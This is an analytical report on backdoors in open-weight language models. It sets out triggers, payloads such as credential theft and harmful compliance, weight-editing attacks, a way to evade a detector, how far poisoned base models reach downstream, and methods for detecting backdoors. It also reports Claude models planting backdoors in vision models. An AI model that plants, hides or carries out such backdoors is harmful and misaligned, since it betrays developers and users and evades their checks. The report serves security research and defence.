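Mada, who works at the security company AISLE, trained a backdoored LoRA adapter for each of five open-weight models with 8 to 117 billion parameters, from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The trigger is a request to fix a bug in the Linux kernel. The payload is an extra line of code that writes "Hacked" to the system log, a harmless stand-in for a real vulnerability. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

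Most training runs used 2,500 examples, about a third of which contained the payload. Another third showed the same bugs in other C programs and operating systems, with correct fixes and no payload, so that the models would learn to insert the payload only in Linux code. In the tests, the payload appeared in all 613 kernel fixes and in none of the 328 other fixes, and the models always repaired the bug they had been asked about. Zero false triggers in 328 fixes is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 0.9%.

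The kernel tests are numerous but not very varied. Mada kept four kernel files out of training and built 463 of the prompts from them. In the two published examples, the code is a short generic function labelled with the path of a real kernel file, so the models may be reacting to little more than the path.

Mada did not fine-tune the models again. A company that fine-tuned one of them on its own kernel patches would supply many direct counterexamples to the backdoor, while a hotel's booking emails would supply none because they contain no kernel code. So the developers an attacker would most want to reach are also the most likely to weaken the backdoor by accident.

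The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear gave a similar demonstration in July 2026. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated news summary, ten malicious training examples were enough to make an open-weight model execute remote code. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that it cost under $100 and took about an hour. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* lists theft of confidential data as another possible payload. These figures describe planting the backdoor, not whether it survives later fine-tuning. In Lelle's adapter experiment, ten examples had no effect but 25 worked, so the number needed evidently varies with the model, the payload and the training.

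### A trigger that every agent meets

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B with a backdoor that activates on the first turn of any conversation in which the model can run commands, so no one has to type a trigger. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer. The model sends a secret (a fake one in this test) from the agent's environment to the attacker, then answers the user normally. The backdoor stays inactive when there is no command tool, so someone who tried the model as an ordinary chatbot would see nothing wrong.

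The backdoor behaved as intended in all 45 combinations of five tool-calling formats and nine test environments, including several where it was supposed to fail quietly or do nothing. It also fired in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told the model not to carry out the backdoored behaviour. In a sixth format, absent from the training data, it fired on only two of six opening messages. A developer who taught the model a new tool-calling format could therefore disable much of the backdoor without knowing it was there.

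Haryati and Zychlinski mainly test the adapter as trained, without later fine-tuning. If a developer trained the model further as an agent, the trigger would probably make the backdoor vulnerable, because any such training set contains first turns where a command tool is available but the answer has no payload. Training on booking emails would provide no such counterexamples, but a product that only drafts replies would also have no command tool for the payload to use.

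Haryati and Zychlinski also describe a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to make a coding agent steal a project's credentials when the prompt contained a secret phrase. The company reported that the phrase always triggered the payload and that prompts without it never did. Ordinary coding data would be unlikely to contain the phrase, so this backdoor would face fewer direct counterexamples than one that fires whenever a command tool is present.

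### Editing a small part of a large model

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, attacked a component that only a few recent models have. It is a large table of learned values that the model looks up by the last few tokens it has read. The same tokens always retrieve the same rows, which the model combines into a vector **e**. It then compares **e** with its current internal state **h** to compute a gate α between 0 and 1. Leaving out a smoothing step, the update is

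new state = **h** + α*W***e**

where *W* is a learned matrix. A trigger phrase retrieves a predictable set of rows, so an attacker can change *W*, the gate or the rows to push the model towards the payload whenever the phrase appears.

The researchers first built a model with 14.2 million parameters to check this mechanism. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.6%, which fell to 0.32% when they closed the gates over the trigger, although the rest of the network could still read the phrase. They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters that Alibaba released in August 2026. They changed only the 0.019% of its parameters that process what the model retrieves from the table, and left the table itself unchanged.

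The backdoor made the altered Qwen model comply with harmful requests. On one set of 115 requests, the model complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. A second version, trained for a different set of 50 requests, complied with 64.0% with the trigger and none without it. Both sets wrapped the requests in wording meant to get around refusals, but the original model complied with at most 3.5% of either set, with or without the trigger. Accuracy on 100 ordinary factual questions was 87% before the attack and 84% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

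Pillar Security, which carried out the work with Fujitsu, calls the backdoor "persistent" in a press release reproduced in IT Business Net's *Pillar Security Discovers ‘BadEngram,’ Exposing Hidden Supply-Chain Risk in Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The word means less there than in the fine-tuning experiments, because the paper's main tests measure the backdoor as planted, before any further fine-tuning. The Qwen attack changed parts of the model that process every input, so a developer who trained those parts could weaken the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning would hardly change table rows that only the trigger retrieves, much as it hardly moves the embedding of a rare word, but the Qwen attack did not use such rows. Fogel and colleagues did not release the altered weights.

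*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an even smaller edit. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. It rewrites fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that they detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date makes an agent download and run the attacker's code. Because these neurons stay off on clean data, they could plausibly survive fine-tuning, like the signature checker of Goldwasser and colleagues, but Pogorelec reports no test of this.

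AI agents can now make such edits themselves. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes work at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which two Claude models were given a plain description of a backdoor and worked out which weights to change. They attacked five open-weight models that read images and text, for under $30 per backdoor, and changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. The attack success rate reached 100% in some cases. An attacker using this method needs much less expertise than the developer of BadSeek did.

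### Code that depends on the customer

In the demonstrations, researchers know what they planted, but when they test a model as its publisher released it, they have to start from its behaviour and work back to a cause. The best-known results of these tests concern Chinese coding models that write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain customers or topics.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test by the company Hirundo of a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The model had to build a web service where users log in and store a secret. The requests differed only in a phrase identifying the customer. Hirundo generated 190 services for each named customer, ran them, and attacked them with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark.

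Services for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. A flaw that exposes each user's secrets to all other users was 28% more common in services for a Hong Kong democracy group. In a smaller test, with 70 services per prompt, the prompt also asked for secure code, and services for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers.

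These are relative increases, so their statistical strength depends on how often the services were hackable in the comparison group. If the rate for the Chinese contractor were 50%, a 19% increase would bring the US rate to 59.5%, or 18 more services out of 190. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 16. That probability would be about one in four if the starting rate were 30%, and about one in 500 if it were 70%. The three headline results also use different measures and comparison groups, and choosing among several comparisons makes it easier to find a gap by chance.

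Luria also summarises two earlier tests with similar results. In 2025, CrowdStrike, a security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when requests mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when they did not. When the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins. Booz Allen, a consultancy, found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, with an increase of 130% for Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo's much smaller figure for the same family of models isn't quite comparable, because its test counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit and compared different customers.

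Hirundo sells a treatment for the problem it reports, and AISLE, Pillar Security and JFrog, where Haryati and Zychlinski work, also sell security products. Such companies have more reason to publish an alarming result than a null one. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Hirundo has put its treated model on Hugging Face, where others can test it against the original. But agreement between three companies would be more convincing if some of the tests came from groups that don't sell security products.

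### Deliberate planting or a side effect

The small size of the effect suggests a side effect more than a planted backdoor. In the DeepSeek test, mentioning Tibet raised the rate of vulnerable code by about eight percentage points, and the model often wrote vulnerable code without it. A publisher who wanted to sabotage particular customers could produce a much stronger effect, as AISLE's adapters did with a few thousand examples. However, a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like ordinary bad code.

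Political training is a plausible cause. Chinese publishers train their models to follow the government's line on subjects such as Tibet and Hong Kong. Haryati and Zychlinski cite work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. A model that has learned to treat a group as an adversary in conversation might also do worse work for that group, even if nobody intended it. Ordinary training text could also contribute if the code that appears near certain topics tends to be less secure.

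All three gaps disappeared after Hirundo trained the model further to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which gives some support to the political explanation. On ten other coding tasks, the retrained model built working services as often as the original. But the same training could have removed a planted link between customer and code, especially if that link relied on the same political associations. It could also have closed the gaps simply by changing the weights. Giving another copy an equal amount of unrelated training would help rule that out. Testing the publisher's checkpoints from before and after political training would be better.

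Developers who build on Qwen3-Coder need to know whether its derivatives inherit the skew. Hirundo's treated model is a derivative, but the company made it to remove the skew, so it doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning would do. A direct test would repeat the same requests, with different customers, on existing derivatives, and would need larger samples than Hirundo's. With the hypothetical rates of 50% and 59.5%, a test with 190 services per customer would miss the gap more than half the time at the usual significance threshold. A test would need about 430 per customer to detect the gap 80% of the time. The small samples also weaken the evidence that Hirundo's treatment removed the skew, because a test of that size could miss a remaining gap.

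### The record of confirmed cases

None of the work described here confirms a deliberately planted backdoor in the weights of a widely used base model. Mada writes that such attacks have already happened in the wild, but the example given is PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* leaves open whether DeepSeek-R1 contains a backdoor. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, though Lazarus is only one technique.

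How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would have been to find a backdoor that did exist. If *p* is the initial probability that at least one widely used base model has a planted backdoor, and *d* is the chance that someone would have found it by now, the probability after no one has found any is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the initial probability of a backdoor is 10% and nobody has found one, the probability falls to about 1.1% if a backdoor would have had a 90% chance of being discovered, but only to about 9.1% if that chance was 10%. The second case probably fits a backdoor that the publisher planted with a rare trigger, because there is no clean copy to compare the model with and ordinary tests would not contain the trigger. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says in Pogorelec's article that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

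Malicious code that runs when a user loads a model is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because scanners can look for it. Haryati and Zychlinski cite JFrog's discovery of such files on public hubs, which shows that attackers do use these hubs. Attackers may have had little need for backdoors in weights while this simpler method still worked. That is a reason to think such backdoors are rare, regardless of how hard they are to find.

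A backdoor could also go unnoticed in an altered re-upload, because a difference from the original weights would not by itself reveal it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in *Ghost Hunt*, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads.

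The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against backdoors that attackers use often than against those they save for one important target. Each use can leave traces, such as stolen credentials or an unexplained command in an agent's logs, that an investigator could follow back to the model. A saved backdoor leaves no such traces until it is used.

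## How far one compromised base model could reach

An attacker who tricks one hotel chain into using a backdoored model has one victim. Planting the refund backdoor in a popular base model could, with the same work, reach every company that builds on that model, including companies the attacker has never heard of. Publishers already benefit from this kind of leverage for legitimate purposes. According to a China Daily article reprinted in CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a widely adopted open model can underlie thousands of products that its developer doesn't operate.

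For one compromised base model to affect many products, many products have to descend from its weights, the backdoor has to survive in a useful share of them, and the attacker has to get the trigger to those. Good data exist only on the number of descendants, and they count uploads to a model hub, not products.

### Counting derivatives

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Qwen's usual share may be lower than 69%, since Lambert and Brand put it at 40% or more, growing slowly, between May 2025 and March 2026.

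Developers also clustered around a few families before Qwen took the lead. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's were the base for 44% in August 2024. An attacker has therefore usually had one obvious family to target. But the leader changed twice in little more than two years, and a backdoor planted in Mistral's models in 2023 would not reach most of the models developers build now.

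On Hugging Face, uploaders can add a tag naming the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count an upload as a derivative if its tag names one of the models they track and it has more than five downloads. They use this threshold because any web request for a model's files registers as a download, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Some spam still passed the threshold and distorted the figures for June 2024. Lambert and Brand also exclude copies repackaged in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers, so that these don't inflate the number of fine-tunes.

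This method misses a lot of inheritance. The hotel chain has no reason to upload its email model, so that model would never appear. The method would also miss models whose uploaders left the tag blank or used another platform, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The tag also records only the immediate parent. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning a Qwen model, but someone who builds on it would presumably name DeepSeek's version as the parent, although the original weights came from Alibaba. The GGUF copies are among the derivatives most likely to keep a backdoor, since compression usually changes a model's behaviour less than fine-tuning does.

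Hugging Face's own totals are broader. According to Constellation Research, which quotes its August 2026 report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. By the end of November, Qwen had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Qwen had about 52% of the three companies' combined total in August, a narrower lead than in the monthly shares. The totals include years of older uploads, and Google's may include descendants of BERT and other models that don't generate text.

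Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* contrasts this with the Hugging Face hub's figure, and notes that the hub doesn't record private deployments or models distributed elsewhere. Looser counting could also explain some of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen.

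The same March report found that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. This supports the leverage argument less than it seems to, because many downloads are of models that nobody would turn into an agent. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It converts text into lists of numbers so that software can search for similar passages, but it can't write text. Automated tests also download small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one download to the count.

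### One release is much smaller than a family

Qwen is a family of models, so an attacker could not compromise all of it at once. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models. If the 151,448 derivatives were spread evenly across them, each would have about 330.

Qwen derivatives are surely not spread evenly across releases, but neither Hugging Face nor Lambert and Brand give the number for each release. Downloads are a rough substitute. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. The Qwen models on those lists had about 1.3 billion downloads in total, and the most downloaded, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, had 207 million, or 16%. If that release also had 16% of Qwen derivatives, it would have about 24,000. Its true share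 is probably lower, because the lists leave out hundreds of less popular Qwen models.

A new release would also need time to collect derivatives. According to research cited by Hugging Face, active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. If a release attracted all of the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives created each day for six weeks, it would gain between 7,600 and 8,800. Some models stay in use much longer, and theCUBE Research notes that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that year. But a developer who switches to each new release would escape the backdoor unless the attacker had also compromised the next one.

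A publisher typically pretrains one model and then makes several releases from it, such as a chat version and a coding version. A backdoor in the pretrained model could reach all of them if it survived the publisher's later training. A backdoor planted in the chat version would reach only that version and its descendants.

### From a base model to a product

Some of the most consequential derivatives barely show up in these counts. One is Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Interconnects described an earlier Composer model as a fine-tune of a large Chinese model too, so Cursor seems to normally build its models this way. Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by May 2026, about one eighteenth as many as the small Qwen image model. Yet a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 that survived Cursor's training could reach programmers who let Cursor run commands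 on their computers.

A product can also use a base model without producing a derivative. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Tencent put DeepSeek's models into some of its main consumer products soon after the release of R1. If a company used the weights unchanged, a backdoor would not have to survive further training, and one such product may matter more than a thousand abandoned experiments on the hub.

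Customers can have trouble telling which base model they are relying on. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that most of the US open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tunes, while others were compressed copies or versions converted for particular chips. A hotel chain that chose an American supplier to avoid Chinese weights could have ended up with them anyway. A Chinese company trying to avoid American weights could likewise end up using a derivative of Llama.

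Even a security team can end up relying on an adapted model. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company analysed the attack with Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model, according to its chief executive, Clément Delangue, in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face CEO：中国AI已领先，美国正因“各自为战”落后* (2026). An attacker who had compromised either Nvidia or the original model's developer could have interfered with the investigation, though nothing suggests that anything was wrong with the model.

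### A rough estimate

A simple product gives some sense of scale:

affected systems = derivatives × share still responsive × share deployed as agents

If a fifth of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives from August still respond to the trigger, and 1% of those run as agents with real permissions, the backdoor would reach about 300 systems (151,448 × 0.2 × 0.01). Only the number of derivatives comes from data, and using the full number assumes that the attacker compromised the entire Qwen family.

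The estimate assumes that the backdoor still works often enough to be useful in one fifth of derivatives, a share no one has measured across the derivatives of a real release. This differs from the 20% attack success rate that Zhan and colleagues found in a single 7-billion-parameter coding agent after clean supervised fine-tuning. If every derivative behaved like that model, about 1,500 systems would each respond to one trigger in five.

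The table varies the factors. The 75% is close to the attack success rate that Zhan and colleagues got with a backdoor designed to persist, although the two figures measure different things. The other percentages are guesses.

| Case | Derivatives | Still responsive | Deployed as agents | Affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole family | 151,448 | 20% | 1% | About 300 |
| Whole family, backdoor fades more | 151,448 | 5% | 1% | About 76 |
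| Whole family, backdoor built to last | 151,448 | 75% | 1% | About 1,100 |
| Whole family, few agents | 151,448 | 20% | 0.1% | About 30 |
| Whole family, many agents | 151,448 | 20% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| Average single release | 330 | 20% | 1% | Less than 1 |
| Most popular single release | 24,000 | 20% | 1% | About 48 |
| Most popular release, unfavourable to attacker | 24,000 | 5% | 0.1% | About 1 |
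| Most popular release, favourable to attacker | 24,000 | 75% | 10% | 1,800 |

The estimate depends most on which release is compromised. It is about 460 times smaller for an average release than for the whole family, and an attacker who compromised an obscure checkpoint would probably reach no deployed agents. Compromising the most popular release could reach anywhere from one system to almost two thousand.

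Nobody seems to have data on the share deployed as agents. It may be well under 1% for models on the hub, since theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of them have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. (Hugging Face gave the figure as about half in March. New uploads can't explain the difference, because even if every model added since then had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about two thirds. The two reports must count differently.)

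Private derivatives could raise the estimate. A company that pays to fine-tune a model usually means to use it, so a private derivative is much more likely to be deployed than a random upload. If there were one private Qwen derivative for every public one, and 10% of the private ones ran as agents, they would add about 3,000 systems to the original 300. Nearly all of the risk would then come from models that no one can count.

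The estimate is also only an average, and very different outcomes can produce the same average. If each derivative independently had a one-in-five chance of keeping the backdoor, the total would nearly always be close to 300. But derivatives of one release share the same backdoor, and many developers use similar training settings, so their outcomes are probably correlated. In the extreme case, the backdoor has a one-in-five chance of surviving in all of them, which would let the attacker reach about 1,500 systems, and a four-in-five chance of surviving in none. The average is still 300. The real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases, as the experiments found large differences between backdoors and between kinds of clean training.

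Compressed copies make the one-fifth assumption look less arbitrary. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. If the 151,448 derivatives include these, they make up 19% of the total. Most conversions probably keep a backdoor, so nearly a fifth of the derivatives might respond to the trigger even if every fine-tune had erased it. However, several conversions of one model for different computers are not really separate products, and someone who runs a model at home is a less valuable target than a company with an agent.

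### What a publisher stands to lose

The most obvious objection is that a major publisher would be foolish to plant a backdoor. Alibaba, for example, wants companies to build on Qwen, partly because that brings customers to its cloud business. A confirmed backdoor would damage trust in every model it had released. No one has yet confirmed a planted backdoor in the weights of any widely used base model.

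Wide reach increases the risk to the publisher. Suppose an attacker regularly uses the backdoor in 300 systems, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 30 systems, it is 26%. Once someone finds the backdoor in one product, investigators can look for it in every other descendant of the same release, so an attacker who uses the backdoor widely is likely to lose it.

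An attacker can keep the chance of exposure closer to that of a single attack by triggering the backdoor in one system and leaving it dormant in the rest. Most of the other systems are valuable only as possible targets, because the attacker didn't know when planting the backdoor which of them would later matter.

Reputation is also a weaker protection if the publisher isn't the attacker. An employee acting alone avoids most of the damage from a scandal, and an intruder or an outsider who poisons the publisher's pretraining data avoids all of it. All of them benefit from the publisher's good reputation because it makes developers more willing to download the model.

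Outsiders have few ways to check the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed as much about its training data as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Disclosure would not expose every attack, because a few thousand poisoned documents are easy to miss among billions, and a publisher could omit them from its disclosure. But without disclosure, a publisher that found a backdoor in its own model would struggle to convince anyone that an outsider had planted it.

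### How many people an impostor would reach

An impostor has no reputation to lose but may not reach many people. If an altered copy did as well as a typical upload, it would have about an 86% chance of staying below 200 downloads. If it reached exactly 200, one download in a hundred led to a deployed agent, and a fifth of those agents kept the backdoor, the expected number of affected systems would be 0.4. theCUBE Research also reports that 1.5% of the hub's models account for 99.2% of all downloads, so nearly all of the potential reach is in a small group of repositories that a newcomer would find hard to join.

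This comparison probably underestimates how many people a determined impostor could reach. Most uploaders aren't trying to attract strangers, and many never advertise their models. An impostor would copy a model that people already want and could fake the copy's popularity, as happened with the imitation OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found.

A more effective approach would be to take over an account that developers already trust. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. One community account, Unsloth, publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of popular models. In the August figures that Constellation Research quotes, it was the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, behind Qwen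 and Google. Meta had about 58,000 derivatives, so Unsloth presumably had more.

Nothing suggests that Unsloth's models contain anything malicious. But an intruder who took over an account like this would have a reach comparable to a major publisher's, across models from several publishers at once. According to The AI Wire's summary, Qwen itself published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, so a user who wants that format will often have to trust someone other than Alibaba.

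### Getting the trigger to the right system

An attacker can use a backdoor only in systems where they can trigger it. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker can put the trigger in something the agent will read, such as a file in a code repository. That is realistic for an agent that works on public code, and for the hotel's email model, since anyone can write to a hotel. Getting a trigger to a model that only summarises a company's internal accounts is much harder. If the attacker could get the trigger to only a tenth of the systems in the original estimate, the 300 would fall to 30.

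An attacker doesn't need to deliver the trigger if it is an ordinary string that turns up by itself, such as a company's name in a file path. A date doesn't need to be delivered either, and it would activate the backdoor in every system at about the same time. But with triggers like these, the attacker loses control over who sees the payload. The common triggers that reach the most systems are also more likely to turn up in a developer's clean data, which would weaken the backdoor, or in tests, which could expose it.

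The payload also has to suit the product. A command that uploads a password file could work in most coding agents, because nearly all of them run the same kinds of commands. But a backdoor that makes the model promise hotel refunds gives an attacker leverage only over hotels, no matter how many other companies use the base model.

These limits matter less to an attacker who needs only one valuable victim. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 companies worth attacking, and each has a 5% chance of building on the compromised release, a 20% chance of keeping the backdoor if it does, and a 50% chance of then encountering the trigger. The attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding against any particular company and, if the outcomes are independent, about a 9.5% chance of succeeding against at least one of the 20. An attacker who wants a specific company would usually do better to attack it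 directly.

An attacker may be able to improve those odds by watching what companies say about their products. Cursor had used a large Chinese model before Composer 2, so an attacker targeting its customers could have guessed that Composer 2 would start from one too. The attacker would still have had to guess which model and compromise it before Cursor downloaded it.

### Who has the most leverage

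The publisher is by far the best placed to plant a backdoor. It controls the training, can put the backdoor in a model that thousands of developers will choose on its merits, and can repeat the attack in each new release as developers move on. An insider would have most of these advantages without sharing the publisher's incentives, but would have to hide the work from colleagues and might not control the last stages of training.

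An impostor has similar control over the weights but usually reaches very few people, and investigators can compare the backdoored copy with the clean original. However, an intruder in a trusted intermediary's account could spread altered copies quickly until the account's owner or a user noticed.

An outsider who poisons web pages could in principle affect more than one family of models and more than one generation, because several publishers may collect the same pages and one publisher may reuse them for years. But the outsider can't choose which models train on the pages or adjust the backdoor to suit them. The strongest results in small agents took roughly half a million poisoned documents, which would be hard to place on the web unnoticed, and the amount needed for a full-sized commercial model is unknown.

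## What a downstream developer can detect or remove

A developer who downloads a base model has its weights, but usually doesn't have its training data or know the trigger. Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because their questions almost never contain the trigger. Even if one question in a 10,000-question benchmark contained a trigger such as "greetings from the north pier", the score would change by at most 0.01 percentage points.

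In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models otherwise trained the same way. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to ten points, falling for backdoors that switch off refusals and rising for those that make the model's tone negative. The researchers noticed these changes only because they had trained a clean version of each model for comparison. Without one, a downstream developer couldn't rule out that an odd score came from the publisher's training choices.

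Safety benchmarks can also miss backdoors. Haryati and Zychlinski note that standard alignment benchmarks did not detect Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing agents, whose trigger was a future date.

### Comparing a model with its clean ancestor

If a developer has a trusted earlier version of a model, they can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model to see what changed. Khilar uses this difference to find words from the trigger without running the suspect model. If a model has learned to detect a trigger token, its early layers should respond to that token differently than before. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the vector x that reaches a given layer of the trusted base model, multiplies it by the layer's weight change ΔW, and measures the length of the result, ‖ΔWx‖.

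These lengths are misleading on their own, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens most. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes:

z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspect model and averages 19 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 8 in the suspect model but averages 3 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 5. "Ledger" is therefore more suspicious, despite its lower score.

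Khilar's weight-based detection method ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty during poisoning that kept the early layers' response to the trigger small, the method missed both triggers tested, at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Khilar also tested only models with at most 0.5 billion parameters, and another weight-based detector that Khilar cites did worse on larger models. Its score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

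The bigger problem for inherited backdoors is that the ancestor may be poisoned too. Let W be the weights the base model would have had without the attack, P the change that planted the backdoor, and H the change from the hotel's training. The hotel's model has weights W + P + H and its ancestor has W + P, so subtracting the ancestor's weights from the model's leaves only H. The clean fine-tunes used for comparison would also contain P. The hotel would find nothing suspicious and might wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

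Weight comparison is most useful for re-uploads and third-party adapters, where a clean original exists. If the publisher planted the backdoor in a chat model, a developer could compare that model with the publisher's earlier pretrained version. This works only if the backdoor was added after pretraining, and the difference would also include the changes from legitimate chat training. Few developers could produce five clean models with similar training for comparison.

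Comparing two models' activations, the internal values they compute while running, also requires the model from before the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that these changes reveal the subject.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a clean model, used as a reference, to match a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. In one test, the suspect model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. On triggered prompts, the difference was about 200 standard deviations above normal, according to *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the same work. The reference has to start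 from a clean model, because one that started from the poisoned release would probably have the backdoor too.

### Raising an alarm when the trigger arrives

A developer could also try to detect the trigger when it appears in an input. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base into directions, keeping the 20 largest from each of two weight matrices per layer. As the model processes ordinary inputs, the method records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any later input that falls outside one of these ranges.

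On 13 backdoored models, the method flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their backdoored agents, it flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. If one customer-service task in 1,000 contained the trigger, the developer would get about 969 false alarms for each correct detection.

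The false alarms came from the data used to set the normal ranges. For the customer-service agent, Boisvert and colleagues used 1,000 examples from its clean fine-tuning data. Most were general tool calls from another dataset, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. For the web agent, they used 10,000 recordings from the same websites, but a different project had collected them, and that difference was enough to make every harmless task look suspicious.

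Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on false alarms for inputs that come from the same source as the calibration data. Each direction has a lowest and a highest value, and the latest of *n* similar inputs has about a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new record for either. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is at most

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^2*t*

A model with 28 layers has 1,120 directions, so this limit is about 89% at *n* = 1,000 and 20% at *n* = 10,000. Getting it below 1% would take more than 220,000 inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan measured far lower rates than such limits suggest, so the method can work with less data if the data match. The hotel could calibrate on its own past emails, but an unusual week of complaints could still set off many alarms. The published procedure also widens the normal range after each alarm, so a second email with the same trigger might not raise one.

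The method also needs a clean ancestor, because it takes its directions from the difference between the ancestor's weights and the fine-tuned model's. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking them from the fine-tuned weights alone. Detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor is can't tell in advance which result to expect.

Another kind of alarm uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which probes almost perfectly separated triggered from ordinary inputs in sleeper-agent models. Some of those probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger. According to the paper, the same probes might fail on other model families or on backdoors trained to evade them.

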